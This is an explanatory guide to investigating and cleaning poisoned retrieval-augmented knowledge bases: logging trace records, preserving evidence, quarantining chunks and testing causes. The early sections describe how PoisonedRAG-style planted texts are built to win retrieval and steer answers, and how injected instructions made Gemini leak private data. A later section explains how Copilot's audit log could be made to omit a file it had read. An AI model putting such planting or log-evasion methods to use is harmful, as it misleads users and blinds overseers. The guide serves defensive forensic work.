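# Investigating and cleaning a poisoned knowledge base after an incident

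## What is a poisoned knowledge base, and what must an investigation find out?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a document store when the question is asked, as well as what it learned in training. This store, called the knowledge base, may hold a company's manuals, a copy of Wikipedia, or web pages collected by a crawler. Operators like RAG because they can update the documents without retraining the model, but anyone who can write to the knowledge base can influence the answers.

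A poisoned knowledge base is one in which somebody has added or altered documents to change the system's answers. Usually nobody notices these *planted documents* going in. An investigation starts when somebody notices a false or harmful answer, the *incident answer*, often with little more than a user's complaint to go on.

### One question through the system

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, usually a paragraph or a few paragraphs long. An embedding model converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings go into an index, a data structure for quickly finding those closest to a given list.

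Now a user asks who the CEO of OpenAI is, an example from *PoisonedRAG* (2025), by Zou, Geng and colleagues. The system embeds the question as well and scores each chunk by how close its embedding lies to the question's:

$$S(Q,T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i))$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ is a chunk, $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce their embeddings, and Sim is a standard similarity measure such as the dot product. The K chunks with the highest scores (the top-K) go into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the context. Experiments commonly use K = 5. If one of those chunks lists Sam Altman as CEO since 2019, the model answers "Sam Altman".

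No step in this basic sequence tests whether a chunk is true. A chunk enters the prompt because it resembles the question, and once there it has the same status as every other chunk.

### What a planted text has to achieve

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from this pipeline. The *retrieval condition* is that the planted text must rank among the top-K for the attacker's target question, since otherwise it never reaches the model. The *generation condition* is that the text, once in the prompt, must move the model toward the attacker's target answer. Their working test for this second condition is whether the model gives that answer when the planted text is its only context.

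The conditions can conflict, since a text that merely repeats the question ranks very high but asserts nothing. PoisonedRAG, the attack that Zou and colleagues built, therefore joins two pieces of text. A language model writes a false passage of about 30 words, for instance that Tim Cook joined OpenAI as its chief executive in 2024. The attacker tests the passage by putting the question to a model with only that passage as context, and has it rewritten if the model does not give the wanted answer. The attacker then puts a second piece of text in front of the passage to make it rank high. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself. One who has the retriever's parameters can tune the wording to raise the similarity score further. Each text took only one to three model calls on average.

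The results appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in knowledge bases of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output contained the attacker's chosen answer, and their main result was a 90% success rate. They tested eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the rate ranged from 88% to 99% across all pairings of model and knowledge base.

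They also planted texts that met only one of the conditions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with Wikipedia as the knowledge base, a text containing only the question was retrieved every time but produced the wanted answer in just 3% of cases. The false passage without the question in front succeeded in 69% of cases, because only about half of those texts ranked in the top five. The two together succeeded in 97%. On HotpotQA, however, whose questions require combining facts from several pages, the false passage alone was retrieved almost every time and succeeded on all the target questions. An investigator who searches only for chunks that open with a copied question will miss planted texts of that kind.

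The set-up favored the attack because the system retrieved five chunks and the attacker had planted five. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five chunks in the prompt were planted, so the model seldom had much true evidence to weigh against the false claim. The models are also several generations old, and all the questions had short factual answers.

Later work suggests that an attacker can succeed with fewer than five poisoned documents. Chang, Li and colleagues report in *One Shot Dominance* an attack that works by poisoning a single document, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) also limits the attacker to one. Competition from legitimate text seems to make attacks less successful. In Salesforce research on agents that search the web, about 80% of queries returned the attacker's answer in controlled tests, compared with nearly 25% when the agents searched among more than 100,000 clean documents.

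### What the attacker may want

The attack described so far aims to produce a chosen false answer, but planted text can also do harm without containing a falsehood. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) examines attacks that plant only true facts favoring one side, to shift the stance of the answer. The paper notes that fact-checking and comparison with outside sources assume the planted content contains a verifiable error, and in these attacks there may be none.

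A second aim is a *refusal*, where the system declines a question it should answer or reports that it has no information. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they damage integrity, availability or confidentiality, and a forced refusal fits best under availability. Tracing has been measured far more on false answers than on refusals.

The attacker may also plant an *injected instruction*, which is text written as a command to the model. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a demonstration named GeminiJack, in which the firm Noma Security shared one Google Doc containing instructions that made Google's Gemini search leak months of private emails and documents. Injected instructions can serve the attacker's other aims too. Zou and colleagues planted a direct order to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the target question came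 up, and it worked for 62% to 93% of questions, depending on the knowledge base.

These aims leave different traces. A chosen false answer tends to echo the planted text, so an investigator can compare the two, but a refusal contains almost nothing to compare. An instruction to send data elsewhere may do its damage while the visible answer looks ordinary, so the first sign of trouble may appear somewhere other than in an answer.

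### Documented incidents

Nearly all public cases concern the open web. In June 2026, the AI summary in DuckDuckGo's search results falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to the AI combining sources badly and partly to a coordinated effort by members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum where people write misinformation for AI systems to absorb. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one of the posts and reports that the answer appeared to have been corrected by August. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum, which it considers satire. Neither article explains how DuckDuckGo identified the posts behind the summary or what it changed.

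A Chinese case from March 2026 gives more detail about the planting. China Daily reported that journalists from the state broadcaster invented a smart wristband, the "Apollo-9", with "quantum-entanglement sensors". China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider working for the broadcaster used a commercially sold tool to spread fake specifications and reviews by fictional customers. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the product, and three days later several platforms were. Ordinary users also got the recommendation, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The people who exposed the poisoning had arranged it, so nobody had to trace it. In June, after the exposure, 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily) found firms still selling such services, now under labels like "source management", as it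 reported in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026).

The closest thing on record to a poisoning of a knowledge base that a company runs itself is a vulnerability. MITRE's *Deloitte AI Assist for Customer unauthenticated RAG corpus read and write* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a Deloitte product with interfaces that required no login. An outsider who knew certain additional parameters could read from the product's document store or inject content into it. Deloitte fixed the vulnerability on 25 March 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none". GeminiJack and a case in which Zenity Labs misled Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single document were both demonstrations staged by security researchers, although *Adversarial Hubness Detector* lists them under real-world incidents.

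None of these accounts describes an operator tracing an answer back to the planted documents and removing them. Published post-mortems of that kind for private knowledge bases are hard to find, if any exist. The measured results on tracing therefore come almost entirely from experiments in which the researchers planted the documents themselves and knew which ones the method should find.

### What the investigator has to establish

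A wrong answer will often have a cause other than planted text. The AI company Seekr gave two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements (Sugue, 2026, *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*). The models scored 95.0% and 92.5% with only the correct statement in the prompt, but accuracy fell when similar statements from other years were included, even though no attacker was involved. A model may also have learned something false in training. Lian Yunbo, an expert at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, advised in the Beijing Youth Daily article first establishing whether the fault arose while the model was learning or while it was gathering material for the answer. Cleaning the knowledge base helps only if the fault arose while gathering material. The complaint itself may also be mistaken or malicious, though the tracing method in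 *Needle-in-RAG*, a 2026 paper, assumes that users report events honestly.

An investigator must find out which passage produced the bad answer, because the prompt held several chunks and perhaps only one of them was responsible. This requires a record of what the prompt contained.

*Which other documents did the same party plant?* Removing one planted chunk may move the next one into the top-K. The party may also have planted documents for questions that nobody has reported yet. A *campaign* is all the documents planted by one party, whatever questions they target.

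An investigator must find out where the poisoned documents came from. Zou and colleagues mention edited Wikipedia pages, malicious websites and insiders with access to a company's knowledge base. If the route stays open, the attacker can plant more documents soon after the cleanup.

*How can they be removed?* Deleting a file may leave behind its embeddings in the index or a summary that another process made from it.

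*Did the removal work?* Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, offer a formal version of the goal. Given a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of reported questions $q_i$, each with its incident answer $t_i$, find the set of texts $\mathcal{D}_p$ in the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$ whose removal minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{i} \mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{R}(q_i, K, \mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{D}_p),\, q_i)\ \text{matches}\ t_i\big)$$

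The formula counts how often the model still gives the incident answer after the top-K texts are retrieved again from what remains. This target is sensible but incomplete. It covers only reported questions, so planted documents aimed at other questions do not affect the score. It also has no penalty for removing legitimate text, so an operator who deleted half the knowledge base might score very well. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure wrongly flagged texts separately.

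### Tracing compared with screening

Most published defences act before the user sees an answer, by inspecting the retrieved chunks or limiting their influence. One common check measures perplexity, roughly how poorly a language model predicts a text, on the theory that planted text reads oddly. RobustRAG has the model process chunks separately and then combines the results, so that a few bad chunks cannot dominate. Zhang and colleagues note that it becomes less effective as the number of planted texts grows.

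Screening has only the question and the chunks to work with, and doesn't know what the attacker wants. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that attackers design planted documents to look relevant, fluent and plausible, so a check on the surface of the text relies on material the attacker controls. An investigator also knows the incident answer and, if the records are adequate, the question that led to it. The investigator can therefore ask whether a chunk pushes the model toward that particular answer, which is a much narrower question than whether the chunk is suspicious. Screening must finish while the user waits, but an investigator can take minutes or hours and can usually read and change the whole knowledge base. By the time an investigation starts, however, at least one user has already received the bad answer.

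Even successful screening may leave the planted documents in the store, where they can be retrieved for the next question. The purpose of tracing is to remove them.

### Two ways of being wrong

Any method that labels texts as planted or legitimate can make two kinds of mistake. Its *false positive rate* is the share of the legitimate texts it examines that it labels as planted. Its *false negative rate* is the share of the planted texts it examines that it labels as legitimate.

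Suppose an investigator runs a detection method on 200 chunks, of which 20 are planted and 180 are legitimate. The method flags 18 of the planted chunks and 6 of the legitimate ones. It missed 2 of the 20 planted chunks, a false negative rate of 10%, and wrongly flagged 6 of the 180 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of about 3.3%.

The share of planted texts that a check catches is close to meaningless without the share of legitimate texts it flags, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues tried a perplexity check that flags any text more surprising than 90% of a sample from the knowledge base. On Natural Questions, it flagged no legitimate texts but missed every planted one. On HotpotQA, against the version of PoisonedRAG tuned to the retriever, it caught every planted text but also flagged 79.7% of the legitimate texts examined.

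The number of texts examined matters just as much. At the same 3.3% false positive rate, the method from the example would flag about 33,000 chunks in a knowledge base with a million legitimate ones, and the 18 planted chunks it catches would be mixed in with them. This is a good reason to start with the chunks that rank highest for the reported question and widen the search carefully. A low false negative rate can also mislead. Later attacks succeed with one document, so the 2 planted chunks that the method missed may be enough to bring the incident answer back.

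## What must be recorded so that an answer can be reconstructed later?

If a user complains about a wrong answer and an investigator then asks the system the same question, a good answer proves very little. Since the first answer, somebody may have edited a document, rebuilt the index or switched to a newer model, and the investigator may have access to different documents from the user. Even if nothing has changed, a model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently.

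To reconstruct an answer, the investigator needs a *trace record* of it, which contains the question, the retrieved chunks, the exact prompt, the model version and the output. The investigator can then do a *replay*, which means running the model again on the recorded prompt, either unchanged or with a part removed. The system has to write the record when it answers, and since nobody knows at that moment which answers will matter later, in practice it has to write one for every answer.

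### The logging pass in RAGCharacter

The fullest published specification of such a record is in *Needle-in-RAG*. The paper's tracing system, RAGCharacter, works in two passes. The first, Pass-0, is an ordinary RAG run that also logs:

- the ranked top-K list, with an identifier for each chunk
- the subset of those chunks that the software actually put into the prompt
- the complete prompt as the model received it, and the model's output
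- the position of each chunk within the prompt, counted in characters

Pass-0 needs only the model call that produces the answer. The second pass starts only when somebody flags an answer, and it searches the logged prompt for the words that caused it.

Unusually, the log also stores the character positions of each chunk $j$ in the prompt as an interval $[a_j, e_j)$, where $a_j$ is the position of the chunk's first character and $e_j$ the position just after its last. A phrase that runs from character $\ell$ to character $r$ of the chunk runs from $a_j + \ell$ to $a_j + r$ of the prompt. For example, if a chunk occupies positions 1,840 to 4,215 and a false claim runs from character 300 to 328 inside it, the claim runs from 2,140 to 2,168 in the prompt. The investigator can blank out those characters, replay the prompt, and afterwards find the same characters in the stored chunk. This calculation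 works only if the software inserts chunks unchanged. If it strips line breaks or escapes symbols, the positions shift, and the log has to hold the text as inserted.

Pass-0 also selects records for the second pass if their output overlaps with the text of a chunk in the prompt. RAGCharacter keeps the full set as well, and operators should do the same. Overlap is a poor rule for deciding what to keep, because a correct answer copied from a legitimate chunk also overlaps and a refusal normally doesn't. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 mini declined to answer between 88% and 97% of the attacked questions, depending on the attack and the knowledge base, so an operator who stored only the overlapping records would lose nearly all of those runs.

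The list leaves out the user's permissions, any rewriting of the question, and the versions of the model, the embedding model and the index. These gaps matter little in a laboratory because the researchers controlled all of these things during their experiments, but in a company any of them may change from one week to the next.

### What each field is for

**Question and search query.** Many systems have a model rewrite the user's question before searching, so that "and what about last year?" becomes a full question that names its subject. A planted document has to rank high for the rewritten version, so an investigator who has only the user's words may be unable to explain why the system retrieved a certain chunk.

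**User permissions.** Company systems often search only the documents the user is allowed to open. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body that publishes guidance on language model incidents, advises logging the user's account and role, and whether the system allowed or blocked access. An administrator who repeats the search without the user's restrictions may get chunks the user could not have received. The same record helps to estimate who else saw the bad answer, since only people with access to the planted document could have got it that way.

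A log of the **ranked chunks and their scores** shows which chunks the planted one was competing against. Logging more of the ranking than the system uses, such as the top 20 when five go into the prompt, is useful because the chunks just below the cutoff will move up after a removal.

The record must include each chunk's **text or hash** and its **boundaries**. The text shows what the model read. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Any edit to the text changes the hash, so a matching hash confirms that a stored copy is the right one, but nobody can turn the hash back into the text. The boundaries are the positions in the source document where the chunk starts and ends. Investigators can use them to trace the chunk to the document, and from there to whoever submitted it.

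The log should record **which chunks were placed in the prompt**, because software may retrieve twenty chunks, reorder them with a second ranking model and drop most of them to save space. A chunk that never reached the prompt cannot have supplied the false claim directly, so investigators can rule it out as a direct source without further analysis. If the log doesn't record how many chunks were included, RAGCharacter's software assumes ten, which may be wrong.

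The full prompt must be recorded because, as well as the retrieved chunks, it holds the operator's instructions and, in a chat, the earlier turns of the conversation. A planted document retrieved three turns earlier may have introduced a false claim, and the model may be repeating its own earlier answer. The chunks retrieved for the last question would then all look harmless.

The record must include the **model version and settings**, because a replay on a different model doesn't test the one that gave the original answer. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, and the seed, a number that starts the random process.

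Investigators need a record of the embedding model and index versions to run new searches, though not to replay the recorded prompt. For example, to find out which other questions would have retrieved the planted chunk last Tuesday, an investigator has to search last Tuesday's index and embed the questions with the same model that embedded the chunks.

If a filter or formatting step comes between the model and the user, the record should hold both the text the model produced and the text the user saw. Otherwise, the investigator may struggle to match a user's complaint to a record. A timestamp and a session identifier also help with this.

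### Why identifiers alone fail

Chunk identifiers are the easiest thing to log, and many systems log little else. Suppose the log for an answer involved in the incident lists chunk 4 of document 123, and an investigator looks up that chunk two weeks later.

If somebody has edited the document in the meantime, the identifier for chunk 4 now points to different text. The editor may be a colleague who fixed a typo, or it may be the attacker. An attacker who can edit a wiki page can insert a false claim, wait for the index to pick it up, and then restore the original wording, so that the identifier in the log leads to a harmless paragraph. The operator may also have re-chunked the knowledge base, for example by cutting documents into pieces of 200 words instead of 400. Chunk 4 then covers a different part of the document, even if the document's text is unchanged.

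*Versioned documents* solve both problems. The store saves each edit as a new version, with its own identifier and the dates between which it was current, and never overwrites an old one. Deleting a document only sets an end date. A chunk's identifier consists of the document version, the version of the chunking settings, and the chunk's start and end positions, so two chunks with the same identifier always have the same text.

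Saved versions of a chunk preserve its text, but they don't show which other chunks it was ranked against. The operator also needs *index snapshots*, which are dated copies of the index. An investigator can use them to repeat a search as of any saved date and find the first one on which the planted chunk reached the top-K. A dated list of the chunk versions in the index takes less storage, but an index rebuilt from it may rank some chunks differently, because many indexes use approximate search, whose results can depend on the order in which chunks were added.

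The recorded prompt and the snapshots serve different purposes, and their results are easy to confuse. *Needle-in-RAG* points out that cutting words from a chunk also changes its embedding, and therefore its rank. If an investigator cuts a sentence from the stored document, repeats the whole search and sees the incident answer disappear, the sentence may have been responsible, or the edited chunk may just have dropped out of the top-K. Replaying the recorded prompt without that sentence removes this doubt because the other chunks stay where they were. The paper acknowledges that its findings hold only for that prompt and don't guarantee what will happen after the operator re-indexes or changes the chunk boundaries.

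### What it costs to store

For example, a system that gives 100,000 answers a day and puts five chunks of about 400 words into each prompt would need to record about 20 kB per answer. This estimate allows roughly 12 kB for the chunks, 3 kB for instructions and conversation, 2 kB for the question and answer, and 3 kB for identifiers, scores, positions and versions.

$$20\ \text{kB} \times 100{,}000 = 2\ \text{GB per day}$$

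Six months of records take about 366 GB and a year about 730 GB, before compression and backups.

The alternative is to log a hash of each chunk and rely on versioned documents for the text. Five 32-byte hashes replace the 12 kB of chunk text, so each record shrinks to about 8.2 kB and six months of records to about 150 GB. In the version store, a million chunks of 2.4 kB take 2.4 GB, and if 1% of them change every day, the old versions add about 4.4 GB in six months.

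| | Full text in each record | Hashes plus versioned documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage for six months | about 366 GB | about 156 GB |
| To recover the prompt | read it from the record | fetch every version and reassemble the prompt exactly |
| If somebody purges a document version | the text survives in the record | only the hash survives |
| Pages fetched live from the web | covered | not covered unless the system saves a copy |
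| Confidential text | copied into the log | stays in the document store |

For a system of this size, 210 GB is a small saving, and full text is the safer choice. Storing only hashes is riskiest just after an incident, when somebody in a hurry may permanently delete the planted document and leave the investigator with only its hash. Hashes make more sense for systems with very long prompts. At 500 kB per answer, the same traffic produces 50 GB a day, or about 9 TB in six months, and most of that would be repeated copies of the same documents.

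Index snapshots take more storage than document versions. A million embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers take about 4.1 GB. Over six months, daily snapshots would need about 750 GB and weekly ones about 107 GB, so a weekly snapshot with a dated list of the changes in between seems a reasonable compromise.

### What standards and products record today

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. Each record, called a *span*, covers one step, such as a search or a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields for AI systems, including one for the query text used in retrieval, separate from the user's messages, and one for the retrieved documents. The entry for each retrieved document should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score. Operators may add more, but this recommended minimum doesn't include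 the document's text, so it isn't enough to reconstruct an answer once somebody edits the document.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out how to record a model call. It separates the model requested, such as "gpt-4", from the one that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613", a distinction a replay needs. It also provides for recording a seed, though it says only that reusing the seed makes the same result more likely. The prompt, the output and the operator's instructions are "opt-in", so software following the conventions omits them unless the operator asks for them. The software may also let operators filter or truncate them, and a truncated prompt may have lost the chunk that mattered.

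Greptime (2026), a database company's guide to the conventions, shows that a Python developer can start recording calls to OpenAI's models with a single line of code, but must switch on content capture separately to record the prompts and answers. An operator may therefore have months of records showing when each call happened and how many tokens it used, but no prompts or answers to replay.

| Field | RAGCharacter's Pass-0 | AI fields of OpenTelemetry |
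| --- | --- | --- |
| Question as typed | yes | opt-in, within the messages |
| Rewritten search query | no | yes |
| User permissions | no | no field |
| Ranked chunks with scores | yes | yes |
| Chunk text | yes, as used in the prompt | only inside a captured prompt |
| Chunk boundaries | yes | no field |
| Chunks placed in the prompt | yes | only by searching a captured prompt |
| Full prompt | yes | opt-in |
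| Character positions | yes | no field |
| Model version | no | recommended |
| Index version | no | no field |
| Output | yes | opt-in |

The conventions were still marked as in development in 2026, so field names and rules may change. They include a field for how many numbers an embedding contains, but many embedding models produce the same number, so an operator should also log the model's exact name. The conventions also cover searches in hosted services, using OpenAI's vector store search as the example. In these services, the provider may do the chunking and embedding itself, and the operator can log only what the service returns. It is safest to save the returned text immediately, because the operator may have no access to old versions of the provider's index.

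A product's records can be incomplete without anyone noticing, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When Copilot reads a file for a user, it is supposed to write an entry naming the file to the customer's audit log. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works for the security training company Pistachio, found that it sometimes didn't. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how to cause the gap deliberately by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. The resulting entry names no file. Korman came across the problem while testing a product that relied on the log, so it could also happen to users who weren't trying to hide anything.

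Microsoft planned a full fix for 17 August. It rated the flaw "important", gave it no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and told Korman it did not plan to inform customers. Korman says Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the same flaw a year earlier. On 22 August, Tony Redmond (2025) reported in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the audit entries now gave details of the SharePoint files Copilot had reviewed to build an answer.

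Anyone investigating a Copilot answer from before the fix should therefore treat a file missing from the log as possibly read. The way the gap was triggered suggests that the software filled in the log from the links in the finished answer, although Korman's account includes no confirmation of this from Microsoft. A RAG system should log each retrieval when it happens, regardless of what the model later cites. Even a complete list of files is far less than a trace record needs, because a long file may contain hundreds of chunks and only one of them may be planted.

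### Privacy, retention and tampering

Trace records are sensitive because users type personal matters into prompts, and full-text records copy passages from documents that only some employees may open. An engineer with access to the log can read those passages even without permission to open the documents. OpenTelemetry attaches a warning about personal data to both the prompt and the output fields.

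For prompts too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping a redacted copy, or a hash with the time, user and model. Both protect the user but limit the investigation. A hash can confirm that a prompt supplied by the complaining user is genuine, but investigators can't replay the prompt unless someone has kept it. A redacted prompt can be replayed, but the answer may differ because the model is reading a different text. Most operators would probably do better to keep the full text for a limited time, encrypted and in a separate store that only a few investigators can open, and to keep the hashes, identifiers and versions for longer.

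How long to keep these records is a matter of judgement. The Centre asks for "sufficient retention to investigate" but gives no figure. Planted text can sit in a knowledge base for months before anyone asks the question it targets, and a user may take weeks more to complain. The document versions and the list of index changes deserve to be kept longest, because they take up little space and an investigator cannot work out when the text was planted without them.

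An attacker with access to the knowledge base, particularly an insider, may be able to reach the logs too. *Needle-in-RAG* excludes tampering with the infrastructure from its threat model, so its results assume an honest log. Operators can at least make tampering visible by linking the records in a hash chain. Let $r_i$ be the $i$-th record, $s_i$ a random number stored with it, $H$ a hash function and $\|$ the joining of two texts:

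$$h_i = H\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(s_i \,\|\, r_i)\big)$$

Each value depends on the one before, so a change to an old record alters every later value. An attacker in full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the operator regularly sends the latest $h_i$ to a separate system that the attacker cannot reach, and later compares that copy with the log. The inner hash protects privacy because the operator can delete a record and its random number, keep only $H(s_i \,\|\, r_i)$, and still verify the rest of the chain. If the hash did not include a random number, somebody could recover a short deleted record by hashing likely guesses until one matched.

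The chain protects a record only after the system has written it, so an audit entry that was empty from the start, like Copilot's, would pass every check.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The main legal duty to keep such logs in the European Union comes from the AI Act and does not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. For many of these systems, the duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act) and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product (under Annex I).

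The Act classifies systems by purpose, so using RAG does not in itself change a system's classification. According to the National Law Review's summary, Annex III includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A RAG system that helps a bank assess loan applicants could well fall under it. A chatbot that answers customers' questions from product manuals normally would not, nor would most internal search assistants.

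Much of the duty falls on the *provider*. An organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if it is the only user, according to the marked-up text of the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, including one it bought. A bank that builds and uses its own loan assistant would be both. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU.

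Providers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control and apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer whose supplier holds all the logs may therefore have none to keep, so it would be wise to agree on access in the contract.

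Article 12 requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. A regulator might well consider retrieved documents relevant to that, but the article does not mention them. It sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. That list includes the reference database the system checked and the input that led to a match, which is roughly what an investigator would want from a RAG system. The article does not explicitly require a loan assistant to log chunk text, prompts or the index version, so logs that comply may still lack the information needed to replay an answer.

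A high-risk system on the market or in service before the new dates comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

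## How do investigators preserve the evidence and test whether planted documents were the cause?

After a harmful answer, it is safer to copy the evidence and take the suspect documents out of retrieval before testing whether they caused the answer. Deleting a suspect document immediately may stop the harm, but it can also destroy the only copy of the evidence. If that document wasn't the cause, the company loses a legitimate document and the false answer comes back.

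### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an *order of volatility*, which means collecting first whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an order for AI systems, from the shortest-lived evidence to the most lasting:

1. the memory of the chips that run the model
2. the assembled prompt, including the retrieved chunks
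3. requests and tool calls travelling over the network
4. the working memory of the server
5. logs of requests and answers
6. the knowledge base and its embeddings
7. saved records of an agent's actions, and its long-term memory
8. the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model

By the time a user complains, the first four items are usually gone. The prompt survives only if the system saved it in a trace record. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their scheme a first scaffold and have not tried it on a set of real investigations. They place logs ahead of the knowledge base, which seems doubtful when the knowledge base has been poisoned. Logs often sit untouched for months, while a colleague, a scheduled update or the attacker can change a document within minutes. An operator should copy both at once.

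Adding texts to the knowledge base after an incident interferes less with tracing than editing or deleting the planted ones. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) simulated later additions by adding ten relevant texts for each question before running their tracing method, RAGOrigin. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still missed no planted texts under any of nine attacks, and it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the legitimate texts examined. However, this test left all the planted texts in place, and RAGOrigin would have had nothing to find if somebody had edited or deleted them.

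The investigator should first suspend the automatic deletion of logs, then export the trace record and take a snapshot of the index and the document versions. Each copy should have a hash, a time and the name of the person who made it, and be stored where people who can edit the knowledge base cannot reach it. If the answer drew on a live web page, the investigator should save both the text the system fetched and the page as it looks now. The two may differ because the owner has changed the page or because the site shows crawlers different text from what it shows people.

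### What a company can establish about somebody else's model

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with *white-box* access has the model's weights and training data. An investigator with *grey-box* access has the logs, prompts and knowledge base but can't see inside the model. Companies that rent a model from a provider usually have this level of access. An investigator with *black-box* access sees only inputs and outputs.

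They illustrate the difference with an invented incident in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm suspects an entry in its knowledge base but finds that the entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The provider, which can look inside the model, links the behaviour to poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data (extra training data used to adapt a model). An outside regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why, and the provider has since updated the model.

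Grey-box access is enough to answer the most important question about a poisoned knowledge base, which is whether the false answer depends on a retrieved chunk. The company can test this by checking which chunks entered the prompt and replaying it. It cannot find out whether the model learned the same falsehood in training, or why the answer followed one chunk rather than another. It may also be unable to prove that the model it tests today is the one that gave the answer, since a provider can change a model without announcing it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to offer *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the exact model and settings that produced it, but they say the field still lacks this capability.

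Until such a link exists, an investigator should first replay the recorded prompt unchanged several times. If the false answer never returns, the model may have changed, and a replay without the suspect passage cannot show whether that passage caused the answer. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can avoid this problem by keeping the model file.

### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

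Quarantining a document keeps it in the store but stops the search from returning it. The simplest way is to mark the suspect chunks and have the search skip them. The search must skip them before it picks the top-K, so that other chunks take their places. The operator also has to clear any saved copies of the false answer, since some systems reuse earlier answers to save time.

Often nobody knows yet which chunk caused the bad answer. The operator can then quarantine every chunk in the recorded prompt, though this temporarily hides some legitimate text. For a narrow question where a wrong answer could be dangerous, such as the dose of a medicine, it may be better to replace the answer with a fixed notice and leave the knowledge base unchanged until the tests are done. The investigator also needs a separate copy of the system, closed to users, in which the suspect chunks are still searchable.

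Permanent deletion can wait. Quarantine is easy to reverse if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

### Rival explanations

A planted document is only one possible explanation for a reported false answer. The model may have made the error on its own, a legitimate document may be outdated or wrong, or the user's complaint may be mistaken or invented. If the system searches the live web, somebody may have manipulated a page that the company never stored.

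Even finding a planted passage in the prompt doesn't prove that it caused the false answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, put the same 100 HotpotQA questions to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with a clean and then a poisoned knowledge base. With the clean one, 17 responses contained the false answer that the attack was meant to produce. With one planted passage per question, 60 did, including 14 of those 17. An investigator who blamed the planted passages for all 60 would have been wrong about nearly a quarter of them.

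### Three tests of cause

The quickest test is to **ask the model the user's question without retrieved text** and compare its answer with the incident answer. If they match, the model can produce the error without retrieval. In the RAGOrigin paper, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 errors from each dataset with no attack present, and report that this comparison correctly identified 97% of them as unrelated to poisoning.

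The 97% figure comes only from errors made without an attack, so it doesn't estimate how often the test would wrongly clear a planted document. An attacker may well choose a falsehood that many people, and the model, already believe. The test also cannot distinguish a planted document from an outdated manual, since either can make the model say something it would not have said unaided. In a company whose store is full of old manuals, a smaller share of innocent errors would come from the model itself, so the test would probably recognise fewer than 97% of them as innocent.

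**Removing the suspected texts and asking again** is the method in the earlier paper on RAGForensics, a tracing system that Zhang and colleagues built around a judge model. After RAGForensics removes the texts it has traced, the investigator puts the question to the whole system again. If the same wrong answer returns, the investigator concludes that no attack caused it. That conclusion holds only if the tracing found every planted text.

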